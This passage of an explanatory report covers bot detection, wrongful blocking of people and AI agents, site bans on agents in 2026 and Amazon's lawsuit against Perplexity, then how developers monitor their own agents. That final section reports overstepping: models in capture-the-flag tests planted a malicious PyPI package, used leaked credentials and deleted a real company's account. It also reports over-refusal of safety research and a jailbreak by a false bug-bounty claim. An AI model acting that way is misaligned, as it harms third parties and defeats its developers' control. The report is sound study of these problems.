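Gundelach and colleagues attribute 82% of the blocks to bot detection, either because the error page carried a security company's marks or because the site treated the browsers differently. The other 18%, or 282 sites, refused every browser that got a response from them, possibly because of the country or data-centre address the browsers connected from. Some of those sites would probably also block a person whose VPN runs through the same data centre. The figures don't show how often sites refuse ordinary customers.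 The researchers also tested only front pages, and login and checkout pages may be stricter.

A site's provider mattered much more than its popularity. At least one of the four browsers failed at 37% of the sites on Cloudflare's network and 26% of those on Akamai's, compared with 5% of those on Google's. Cloudflare's free plans turn on bot detection by default, so many of these refusals probably reflect a setting that the site's owner never considered. A mistake in such a setting also affects many sites. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of all websites used Cloudflare in May 2026.

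Some legitimate visitors are automated and have no user waiting for an answer. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, points out that journalists and watchdogs use automated access to find security flaws and investigate discrimination, and that the Internet Archive needs it to preserve old pages. Researchers who study the web also depend on it, and blocks can distort their results without their knowing. Gundelach and colleagues read 81 studies based on automated browsing and found that 83% didn't mention blocking. They cite an earlier crawl in which 291 of 10,000 popular sites blocked headless Chromium, compared with 1,521 in their own crawl. The two studies used different methods, so the real increase may be smaller than fivefold.

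None of these measurements covers people who use screen readers, but there is good reason to expect detectors to mistake some of them for agents. A screen-reader user typically moves between links and boxes with the keyboard, which produces few or no mouse events. The detectors that Choudhary and colleagues trained treated that as a sign of an agent.

### What a puzzle costs the people who get one

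A site can show a suspicious visitor a CAPTCHA instead of blocking it, which gives people a way through. In the most detailed study of how people cope with CAPTCHAs, *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) paid 1,400 people to solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds then in use. They compared their results with the best that earlier studies had reported for bots.

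| Puzzle | Time for people | Success of people | Time for bots | Success of bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | Under 1 second | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCAPTCHA pictures | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |
| Geetest, a sliding puzzle | 28–30 seconds | Not measured | 5.3 seconds | 96% |

The success rate for distorted text is the rate at which participants agreed with each other, and many of their disagreements were only about capital letters. Even so, bots were already more accurate than people at every puzzle with figures for both.

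The study also contains something close to a false-positive rate for reCAPTCHA. Google's software let most participants through after they clicked a box, which typically took under four seconds, and gave the others a picture puzzle. About 15% got the puzzle on the easiest setting and 29% on the strictest. The researchers were fairly confident that all the participants were human. But someone who solves ten CAPTCHAs in a row for pay may look more suspicious than an ordinary visitor, so the rates on real sites could be lower.

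Based on these numbers, if the site in the million-session example showed its 9,900 wrongly flagged visitors a picture puzzle instead of blocking them, they would spend a total of 55 hours on it, at 20 seconds each. About 1,900 would fail at the first attempt.

Older people took an average of 0.09 seconds longer for each year of age. At that rate, a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds more than a 20-year-old, although only 58 participants were 60 or over. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA in real use, found that people were 35% slower on their first attempt than on their tenth. People who rarely see these puzzles therefore lose more time on each one.

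Blind people can't solve picture puzzles and need an audio version. Searles and colleagues cite a study from more than a decade earlier in which audio puzzles took 28.4 seconds on average and distorted-text puzzles took 9.8 seconds. They didn't test audio puzzles themselves because they saw none when they created accounts on popular sites, although reCAPTCHA offers them behind a button.

In a follow-up experiment, 574 people started a task that involved ten CAPTCHAs, and 174 of them (30%) gave up. Those who thought the task was about creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who knew it was about CAPTCHAs, and nearly half of the quitters in that group left before solving the first one. No shop would set ten puzzles, but the participants lost money by leaving, so the experiment doesn't give a good estimate of how many customers one puzzle drives away.

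### AI agents that fail at sites that want them

In October 2026, users of several new agents began to complain that websites were turning them away. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), an extract from a report by The Verge, names Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and a service called Instinct. Most of the companies it lists had chosen to refuse agents. Amazon, for instance, calls Muse a safety risk, as Fielding (2026) reports in *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*.

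Other failures were accidents. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026) distinguishes them from deliberate blocks, drawing on *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) and TechCrunch's reporting. Walmart and other retailers agreed to let Muse shop on their sites, but Walmart's site still asked Muse to confirm that it was human, which can interrupt a purchase. InternetUA reports a company statement that these checks were not designed to stop Muse. The property site Zillow admitted that its defence against scrapers sometimes blocks agents it allows.

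Zillow's admission is the clearer of the two, because the company had a policy of letting certain agents in, but its own software sometimes failed to recognise them and blocked them. It also shows that an agreement between companies isn't enough, since the software that decides whether to answer a request has to recognise the agent too.

In several cases, it is hard to tell from outside whether a company blocked agents on purpose. Users told The Verge that their agents could no longer open Cars.com and Amtrak. Either company might have banned agents, or changed a security setting for some other reason. The Verge also reports that Delta Air Lines prevents agents from booking tickets. According to InternetUA, Delta said only that it has no system for bookings by outside agents, and didn't confirm that it was deliberately blocking any.

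InternetUA reports that since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has blocked agents by default on pages with advertisements at new domains, though owners can change this. An owner of such a domain who has never opened the settings page blocks agents without having chosen to, and may not know it.

These accounts come from users' complaints and companies' statements, so they show that accidental blocks happen at large sites but not how often. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, expects that sites that keep blocking agents by accident will show more "prove you are human" screens to everyone, including human visitors.

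### Costs that never reach the accounts

When a shop's software blocks a legitimate customer, its records show a blocked visitor but not a lost sale. If 3% of the 9,900 wrongly blocked visitors would each have placed an order worth $5 in profit, the shop loses 297 orders and about $1,500 in profit.

The loss is larger if the customer doesn't come back. In the earlier checkout example, refusing a good customer cost $5 and accepting a fraudulent order cost $95, so blocking made sense above a 5% chance of fraud. If the customer would have placed ten more orders, refusing them costs $55, and blocking makes sense only above 37%. A shop that counts only the current sale will therefore block far too readily.

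Agents make such losses harder to notice. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* that most agent requests go to product and search pages, so a shop that looks for wrongful blocks among its abandoned baskets will miss many of the agents it stopped. Ginzburg (2026) argues in *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend someone else* that agents don't complain when a site turns them away but stop sending it customers. Ginzburg runs an AI company and has an interest in the argument. It is uncertain whether agents learn to avoid a shop in the long run, but an agent that can't open one shop during an errand will buy from another.

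Mistakes are harder to notice when a site shows false prices than when it blocks users. Suppose a shop sells a teapot for $34 but mistakes a customer's agent for a scraper and shows it a price of $52. The agent buys the teapot elsewhere for $39. The customer has paid $5 too much and the shop has lost the order, but its log shows a page served successfully. Neither the customer nor the shop has any reason to suspect a mistake.

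People who do notice a block often can't find out why it happened. Of the 110 sites on Akamai's network that blocked one of the browsers in the study by Gundelach and colleagues, 103 returned an error page with no sign of a security company. Visitors can't tell such a page from a broken website, and an agent may well tell its user that the site is offline. People who don't know they were blocked won't appeal, and even those who know may find that the contact form is on the site they can't open.

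### Why sites rarely know their own error rate

To calculate its false-positive rate, a site has to know how many of the visitors it blocked were legitimate. It can't observe this, because the block ended the visit before the visitor could buy or steal anything. Complaints give a minimum count, because only persistent customers complain.

Solved CAPTCHAs are a poor measure of how often a site flags people by mistake, though some owners may use them that way. Searles and colleagues report that people solved reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles 81% of the time and bots 85%, so the pass rate would be nearly the same whatever the mix of people and bots among the flagged visitors. If every flagged visitor were a bot, a site that counted each pass as a detector mistake would conclude that 85% of its flags were wrong.

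Owners also have little reason to check for customers blocked by mistake. A monthly report that the software stopped 19,400 threats makes the software seem like good value, but doesn't show that 9,900 of them were customers.

### Ways to measure wrongful blocks

The most direct way to measure wrongful blocks is to admit a few flagged visitors at random and observe what they do, as Stripe did with suspicious payments. If the site in the example admitted 1% of the 19,400 sessions it flags, it could observe 194 sessions. About 95 would be abusive and 99 legitimate, so the site would estimate that 51% of its blocks are mistakes, give or take seven percentage points. Across all 19,400 flagged sessions, that is about 9,900 wrongful blocks, or 1% of the site's legitimate sessions.

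The test lets in 95 abusive sessions on top of the 500 that the detector already misses, and halving the uncertainty would mean admitting four times as many flagged sessions, about 380 of them abusive. The sample also contains too few sessions from small groups to support conclusions about them. For example, if one flagged session in 20 comes from a Tor user, the sample contains about ten Tor sessions. The site can admit a larger share of flagged Tor sessions and correct for this when it calculates the total.

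To measure how often it mistakes legitimate customers for thieves, a bank could send a code by phone to each customer whose login looks suspicious and count how many logins turn out to be genuine. It can't let likely thieves into people's accounts just to collect statistics. A shop could let flagged visitors read its pages but not pay.

The site has to track every visitor it admits for long enough to learn the outcome. An order that nobody disputes within two months was probably honest. Most visitors only read a page and leave, which produces no such evidence, so the site will have to count them as legitimate if they caused no noticeable load.

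Sites can also look for wrongly refused logins without letting any abuse through. One way is to match each refused login to later events. If the same customer logs in successfully from another network an hour later, or calls the support desk, the refusal was probably wrong. This method misses everyone who gave up, so it gives a minimum count of wrong refusals.

The other way is to copy the method of Gundelach and colleagues and send test visits to one's own site. A tester opens the same page several times within a few minutes and changes one thing each time, such as the browser, the address or the use of a screen reader. If the site refuses only one version, the tester has found the trait responsible. Walmart could have found its problem with Muse by having Muse place an order every morning. Such tests show which customers a site turns away, but the site needs other data to learn how many.

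### Fewer mistakes, or the same mistakes for other people

Judging visitors by their behavior should spare many of those that sites now block for being automated. The 590 sites that let headless Chromium in after its name was changed had been blocking it because of the name, since its behavior hadn't changed. A site that judged only behavior would have let it in both times.

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence that this can work. Acting on the most damaging sessions helped shoppers nearly as much as acting on every self-declared bot, while affecting about a fiftieth as many sessions. Separating an agent's users, for instance with the Hashed User ID that Rijo describes, should help for the same reason. Mozilla suggests that VPN companies could vouch for their subscribers under PACT, so sites could limit individual subscribers instead of everyone at a shared address.

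Agents could also make detection easier by showing that they follow rules. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file, similar to robots.txt, in which a site lists what agents may do there. Sites could then admit the agents that comply and focus detection on the rest. The proposal rests on a suspicion that many agents would comply if given the chance, which is plausible for well-known operators. However, an abusive agent could follow the file's rules until it reached the login page and break them there.

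The evidence is much less encouraging when a site has to infer intent instead of measuring harm. With false alarms limited to 1%, Srivastava and Paul's fraud detectors caught only 26% of the attacks. At those rates, the site with a million sessions would block 2,600 abusive sessions and 9,900 legitimate ones, so nearly four in five blocks would be mistakes. The detectors judged payments with artificial frauds, and detectors for website visits may do better. Still, there is no reason to assume that judging intent will block fewer honest users.

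Judging agents only by their conduct may also block legitimate users who were not blocked before. Suppose a man orders medicines for four elderly relatives. He asks his agent to log in to all four of their pharmacy accounts, and it does so within a minute from his home address. On a site that ignores automation and judges only conduct, this would look like the start of credential stuffing, because one visitor is trying several accounts in quick succession. The bot Gillmor described, which a consumer group uses to check whether a shop charges people different prices, would also look odd because it repeatedly requests the same product under different identities.

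Judging users by their movement is particularly risky. Precursor checks for the arcs and tremors of a hand on a mouse, which someone who uses a keyboard or steers the pointer with their head won't produce. Cloudflare has published no figures on how often it misjudges disabled people.

These findings suggest that judging conduct reduces mistakes where a site can measure the harm directly, as with an overloaded cache or a long run of failed logins. Where a site can only infer harm from unusual behaviour, judging conduct probably shifts many of the mistakes from people with unusual software to people with unusual habits or bodies. Testing this would require running both methods on the same visitors and comparing the error rates for each group, because the average error rate could fall while the rate for a small group rises. For example, if a site cut its wrongful blocks from 9,900 to 5,000,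 but 2,000 of the remaining blocks fell on the 10,000 sessions from people who never use a mouse, those people would be wrongly blocked in one session in five.

They would also have fewer ways around the problem. A blocked VPN user can turn the VPN off and try again, giving up some privacy, but a person who steers the pointer with their head can't use a hand instead.

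## Reasons to refuse agents even when they mean no harm

Some website owners refuse an agent even when they have recognised it correctly and have no reason to doubt its user's honesty. They object to automation itself, because a site that works well for human visitors can lose money or break down when software visits in their place.

In the Cloudflare paper that sets out the Intermediation Principle, Becker argues that sites can have reason to refuse even agents that mean no harm. Agents never need rest, can do many things at once and accept "friction no person would", a phrase Rijo quotes from the paper. Sites plan their capacity and earn money on the assumption that visitors have human limits.

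### Honest visits on an inhuman scale

An agent can visit far more shops than its user would, which adds to every shop's traffic without adding customers. Suppose 1,000 people each want a pair of running shoes and 500 shops sell them. If each person visits five shops, the average shop gets 10 visits and sells two pairs. If everyone sends an agent and each agent visits every shop, the average shop gets 1,000 visits and still sells two pairs. Limiting how often each visitor can come doesn't help, because no agent comes more than once.

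How much this matters depends on what each visit costs to serve. If a visit costs the shop a hundredth of a cent, the extra visits cost it about ten cents in total. A travel site that pays two cents per visit to look up live fares would spend $20 on the same 1,000 visits, compared with 20 cents for the original 10.

Sites also rely on friction to ration things they give away. A restaurant can take free bookings because few people bother to reserve tables at six places for the same evening. An agent could easily make all six reservations and cancel five an hour before dinner, and its user might never know. But some friction doesn't deserve protection. A company that keeps customers on the phone for 40 minutes before they can cancel a subscription is counting on them to give up, and an agent that waits on hold for its user is helping them.

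### Which problems good intent would remove

Becker lists 14 problems that agents cause for sites, and argues that the sites bear the cost of nearly all of them. Rijo's examples include disputed orders, abused passwords and articles read without anyone seeing an advertisement. Problems of this sort fall into four broad kinds, and good intent on the part of the user and the operator would remove only some of them:

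| Kind of problem | What good intent would remove | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and disputes | Stolen cards and false claims that an order was unauthorised | Orders that the agent got wrong |
| Credentials | Logins with stolen passwords | Customers' own passwords in an operator's hands |
| Revenue | Free trials claimed under invented names | Pages read without advertisements, and customers who no longer visit |
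| Capacity | Deliberate attempts to overload a server | Large numbers of honest agents |

Good intent mainly protects against fraud, and doesn't prevent honest mistakes. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) compares AI agents to brokers and estate agents, who work with incomplete information and can act against a client's interests without meaning to. AI agents differ in that millions of people may soon use them at once. When an agent orders the wrong size, the shop may have to pay for the return even though nobody cheated.

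Giving passwords to agents creates security risks even when everyone involved is honest. A customer may share her bank password only to have her bills paid, but the agent's operator then holds the passwords of many customers, and one break-in could expose them all. The bank also loses a useful warning sign, because a login from an unfamiliar machine in a data centre used to suggest a thief and now may be the customer's agent.

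An agent can cost a business revenue without meaning any harm. If a news site earns one cent in advertising each time someone opens an article, an agent that reads ten articles to answer a question costs it ten cents. A more careful agent might read twenty and cost it twenty cents. Agents also make free trials harder to offer. Cloudflare points out that a business can easily give a free week to a person or a company, but not to an agent with no stable identity, because one person can run dozens of them. Someone who uses several agents may collect several trials without intending to cheat.

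A perfect detector of bad intent would therefore do a lot for a bank's fraud department and very little for a newspaper.

### The refusals of autumn 2026

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, in September 2026 after asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from it. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

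Other large companies followed in October. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab now block agents from customers' accounts, citing security. Delta Air Lines prevents agents from booking tickets, though it has not confirmed that this is deliberate. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, says it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme (Owen, 2026, *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work*).

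The banks have the strongest case. If refusing a genuine login costs a bank $5 and letting in a thief costs it $5,000, then by the earlier formula it should block any login with a more than 0.1% chance of being a thief's. Few agents could meet that standard without some proof that the customer had sent them.

Yelp's position is about money, and Neely suggests it may be "a price list, not a principle". Reviews are what Yelp offers, and when an agent reads them out to its user, Yelp gets no visit and no chance to show an advertisement. It is therefore reasonable for Yelp to charge for them, whatever the user intends.

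Amazon's commercial and security motives are harder to separate. According to Neely, such bans make commercial sense because a business that has spent twenty years building a direct relationship with its customers doesn't want an intermediary to answer their questions, keep their data and take a share of the profit. Amazon also sells prominent places in its search results, which an agent can ignore. The security concerns may still be genuine, since Wu and colleagues found that attacks on open-source agent software succeeded about a third of the time. But Amazon would have good reason to refuse Muse even if nobody could trick it. Meta replies that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer using it.

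### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon had already gone to court to keep out another agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Amazon's account in Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, but Perplexity later resumed it and disguised Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

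Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to put a name in the User-Agent header that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over its agent, Comet, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon complained that Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping on the site worse and put customers' privacy at risk. Amazon argued that an agent needs the site's permission as well as the customer's, and that Perplexity had hidden Comet because it didn't have Amazon's permission.

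A few months earlier, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading blocks on its crawlers, Perplexity argued that an agent carrying out a specific request should be able to reach anything its user could, according to Fast Company Middle East. By that reasoning, Comet has no more duty to announce itself than any other browser. Perplexity also had a practical reason not to identify Comet, since Amazon had made clear that it would use the name to block the assistant. On appeal, Perplexity also argued that Amazon's ban was an attempt to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

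On 9 March 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it, whether or not customers had let the assistant into their own accounts. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls calling the decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents.

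Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, which suspended the ban while it considered the case. Law360 reports that one judge at the June hearing worried about "unintended consequences" from applying a computer fraud law written decades before such agents existed.

On 4 August 2026, a panel of three judges overturned the injunction. Much of their reasoning depended on how Comet works. A passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) explains that when a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity itself does not. If Perplexity never accessed Amazon's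 computers, whether it had permission hardly matters, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had ruled on this question before.

The panel also weighed the effects of a ban. Judge Milan Smith wrote that it "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

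Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt on 10 September. Perplexity's agent can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for its users while the lawsuit continues in the district court.

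The judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and set no general rule for AI agents, Retail Insight Network reports. Cooley adds that claims based on contracts, terms of service or other kinds of wrongdoing remain open, and that a more autonomous agent might get a different result. Muse could be one such case, because it works in a browser on a rented machine, so a court couldn't say that its requests come from the customer's own computer.

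The decision also doesn't require Amazon to serve anyone's agent. It removed one legal option, but Amazon still blocked Muse about seven weeks later. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers writing for retailers, call the ruling an early and influential guide to the legal responses available to retailers.

The court treated the agent as the user's tool, while Komaitis and Chowdhury see it as an intermediary with failings of its own. The court's view could help shops in one respect, because if the user is the one who visits Amazon, the user can less easily blame the agent for an unwanted order.

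### Whether agents distract from ordinary bots

Some engineers think the debate about agents' intent distracts from the software that does most of the damage. Castle's *While anti-bot vendors talk about AI agents* makes this argument, although Castle itself sells bot detection. A criminal who wants to try stolen passwords on 50,000 accounts will probably still write a program for the job, using a language model to write it faster, rather than ask Comet to log in to the accounts one by one.

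An AI model can help a criminal work out what a site's detection script measures and what data it sends back. A program built with that knowledge then forges the data without running a browser, so the site might receive a convincing record of mouse movements that never happened. AI may have helped build every part of such an attack, even though no AI agent visits the site.

The traffic figures give Castle some support. Thales classed 40% of web traffic in 2025 as bad bots, while Packer found that agents acting for a person made up 0.2% of visitors in late 2026. Castle gives no numbers for how often forged data gets past commercial defences, but the attack it describes would undermine any risk score that relies on measurements from the visitor's browser.

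Castle also objects that "intent" is too vague for a customer to check. A company that buys a bot detector can count the fake accounts that criminals opened, the password attacks that reached the login page and the hours its staff spent cleaning up, but it can't easily tell how often the software guessed intent correctly. This is a good objection to inferring intent, but everything on Castle's list is an outcome, so its argument is compatible with judging visitors by the harm they do.

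Judging intent still requires detecting automation, and even Cloudflare concedes that the ability to detect it "remains critical". A site that discovers forged mouse data has strong evidence of deceit, because few honest agents would go to so much trouble. It would miss that evidence if it ignored whether visitors were automated.

### The user's claim to choose a helper

People already choose the software that reads the web for them. A browser can block advertisements, translate a page or read it aloud to someone who can't see it, without asking the site's permission. On this view, an agent is one more such tool. EFF defends the Ninth Circuit's decision on these grounds, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the assistant. Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of Perplexity. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight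 First Amendment Institute, which works on free speech, filed a separate brief. According to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, they urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

The claim that users have a right to a helper is strongest when an agent does roughly what its user could have done. A man with arthritis who has an agent fill in an order form puts no more load on the shop's website than if he had typed it himself. The claim weakens when the agent checks 10,000 prices every hour, which no customer could do. A right to a helper would justify access at a roughly human pace, but it wouldn't settle who should make up for the lost advertising revenue.

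A ban's effects also depend on who imposes it. If a small sock shop refuses agents, their users buy socks elsewhere, and most of the harm falls on the shop. If Amazon refuses them, every shopping agent becomes less useful because it can no longer check whether the largest online shop has a better price. Amazon also has its own AI shopping assistant, which would benefit if its rivals were kept out. A ban that protects customers can therefore also protect Amazon's position, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive matters. Amazon's security argument would be more convincing if the company published conditions that any operator could meet and admitted those that did.

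Forcing large shops to admit every agent wouldn't necessarily produce more competition. Meta and OpenAI are large companies too, and if most people shopped through two or three agents, the operators of those agents could decide which shops customers hear about. Neely thinks the web might split into sites that admit agents and sites that don't, with whoever controls distribution deciding who wins.

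### Admitting agents on other terms

Besides treating agents exactly like people or refusing them, a site can build a separate entrance for them. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes two methods. Markdown for Agents gives an agent a plain-text version of a page, which uses less bandwidth and takes less work for the language model to read. WebMCP lets agents carry out tasks on a site directly, without having to find and click buttons designed for people. Both should reduce the load on the site, but neither replaces lost advertising revenue. A shop could also use a separate entrance to show agents higher prices or fewer products, so users would still want a way to check the ordinary page.

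Other sites restrict agents only on certain pages. Cloudflare's default for new domains blocks agents on pages with advertisements but still admits search crawlers. This protects advertising income while still letting agents use the checkout. But a rule based on purpose is hard to apply when one bot has several purposes. Google's main crawler collects pages for both search and training, so CHEQ warns that an owner who blocks training may unintentionally block Google's search crawler too.

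Limits of the kind Loosemore recommends could help a bank but not a newspaper. A bank could, for instance, let anyone logged in read a balance but ask the customer to confirm a transfer by phone.

Charging for access addresses the loss of income more directly. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) announced tools that let site owners charge for access as well as refuse it. The company had previously offered paid access for crawlers, and in August it announced wallets for agents, which extend paid access to any program and any resource (Manic, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, 2026). An agent can also choose to identify itself with its wallet, which would help a business limit free trials.

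People dislike making many small payments, which is one reason news sites sell subscriptions. Fortune (2026) points out that agents don't mind, so a site could sell single articles for pennies. A price would also reduce the load on the shoe shops without requiring them to know anything about the agents' intentions. If each shop charged an agent one cent per visit, visiting all 500 would cost $5, more than most people would save by finding the cheapest pair. An agent might visit 20 shops for 20 cents instead, and the average shop would get 40 visits rather than 1,000.

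Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes a different arrangement, now in beta, in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's work and Cloudflare handles the billing. A publisher could earn money each time its article contributes to an answer, even if the AI company fetched the article only once. But the publisher has to trust the company's reports, because it can't see the answers being written.

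Any price that applies only to agents gives them a reason to pass as people. An agent that signs its requests might pay ten cents to read ten articles, while one that works inside its user's Chrome and doesn't identify itself reads them for free. To charge the second agent, the publisher has to detect it, which may be almost impossible from its network traffic and browser traits alone.

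## How AI developers judge the intent and effects of their own agents

A publisher that wants to charge agents has to detect them first, but AI developers already know that every agent they run is software. So knowing that an agent is automated doesn't help them decide whether to stop it. An agent that fixes a bug in the company's code and one that copies the company's passwords are equally automated, and both may run on the same model.

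AI control means building safeguards that should work even if an AI model acts against its developers. Examples include limited permissions, closed test environments and monitors. Monitors are systems, often AI models themselves, that read an agent's actions and flag suspicious ones. They can check whether someone with the authority to allow an action did so, what the agent was trying to achieve, and what the action did or is about to do.

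### What a developer sees

Developers have far more evidence about an agent than a website does:

| Evidence | A website that the agent visits | The developer that runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Nothing, unless the agent declares them | The full text |
| Reasoning | Nothing | The notes that the model writes before it acts, called its chain of thought |
| Actions | Requests to that site | Every command and request, to any site |
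| Activity inside the model | Nothing | Measurements that researchers can partly interpret |
| Effects | Orders, disputes and load on its own servers | Whatever results come back to the agent |

A developer can read the request and its agent's notes to find out why the agent ordered a teapot, while the shop has to guess. But the developer may know less than others about the agent's effects. If an agent damages another company's system, that company may notice long before the developer does.

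### Users who ask for harm

Some of the harm that agents do begins with their users. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Keifer Lee (2026) studies how a hypothetical AI company might detect such users. AI companies don't publish records of confirmed misuse, partly because the records would show how much got through and which patterns the detectors look for. Lee therefore simulated the users of an AI service. About 98% of their sessions were harmless. The rest included jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, and distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own model.

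Like the website systems described earlier, Lee's detector scores whole sessions, because a series of refused prompts is more suspicious than a single one, which may be innocent. Lee's use of timing is less convincing. Lee expects requests at regular intervals to come from bots and irregular ones from people, but many honest customers of an AI company use its models through software, so regular timing may show only that a customer has automated some work.

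The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels, which Lee knew because the simulation had created them. A score of 1 means a detector catches every malicious session without a false alarm. The same detector scored 0.313 against the labels a company's safety team would realistically have, which are late, incomplete and sometimes wrong. Suppose, for example, that a service has 1,000 malicious sessions and its staff learn about 300 of them. A perfect detector would flag all 1,000, but 700 of those flags would look like mistakes in the company's records.

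The high score is little evidence of how well the detector would catch real misuse, because the detector learned from patterns that Lee had built into the simulation. The gap between the scores is more informative, since a real company can calculate only the lower one. A company that tuned its detector to match its own records might train it to ignore attacks that staff had missed.

Scoring sessions one at a time also misses campaigns spread across many accounts. Lee cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could match. A developer can detect such a campaign only by comparing accounts, just as a site has to compare visitors to detect password guesses spread across forty home IP addresses.

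### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Intent is especially hard to infer in security work. A bank's engineer who wants to test a known flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may send a model identical requests. Asking them why they want help doesn't help much. Lee describes an attacker who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into ten Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker got Claude's help by claiming to work for a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws.

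Developers can instead check who is asking. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes Project Glasswing, which gives invited organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for defensive security work. They get it without the classifiers (programs that detect and block requests for cyberattacks) that come with Fable 5, Anthropic's general-release model.

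Such programmes help the people they admit but can make things worse for everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people ask for code that exploits a particular flaw, and 50 of them are attackers. If the developer verifies 600 of the defenders, the remaining 400 people include all 50 attackers. Attackers now make up 12.5% of unverified users, up from 5%, so the developer has more reason to refuse the whole group, including the 350 honest users. Many of those are probably students, volunteers and staff of small firms whom the developer overlooked.

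Verification also has the same weakness as a signed web request. It identifies the customer but doesn't show what the customer will do. Criminals can steal a verified account, and some verified users may be dishonest.

Wrongful refusals also harm people whose honest work resembles misuse. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to help with the research. The tasks were all in AI safety, so the results don't show how often models refuse computer security staff, but a model that reacts to alarming subject matter would probably make the same mistake in both fields.

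### Harm without concealment

Agents can also do harm that nobody asked for. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. In these security tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models also had no instructions on which systems they could attack.

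Mythos 5 set out to plant malicious code on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It had read that an employee of the fictional company would regularly install a package whose name nobody had yet registered. To open an account, Mythos 5 tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then settled for a disposable email address. Fifteen outside machines installed its package. One of them leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a real security company's database.

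In another incident, Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded the email addresses of the company's users and deleted an account.

None of the models tried to hide its actions, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the exercise, so a monitor that checked only for deceit or secret plans would have flagged nothing. Anthropic still judged the models misaligned, meaning that they didn't act as their developers intended. It found them reckless, because they kept working on the task when this could cause harm, and their reasoning biased towards conclusions that let them continue. Unlike the forty honest agents that overload a shop, none of which can know about the others, Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its targets were real.

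Anthropic was more lenient at first. In July, it attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

### What the model said and what it did

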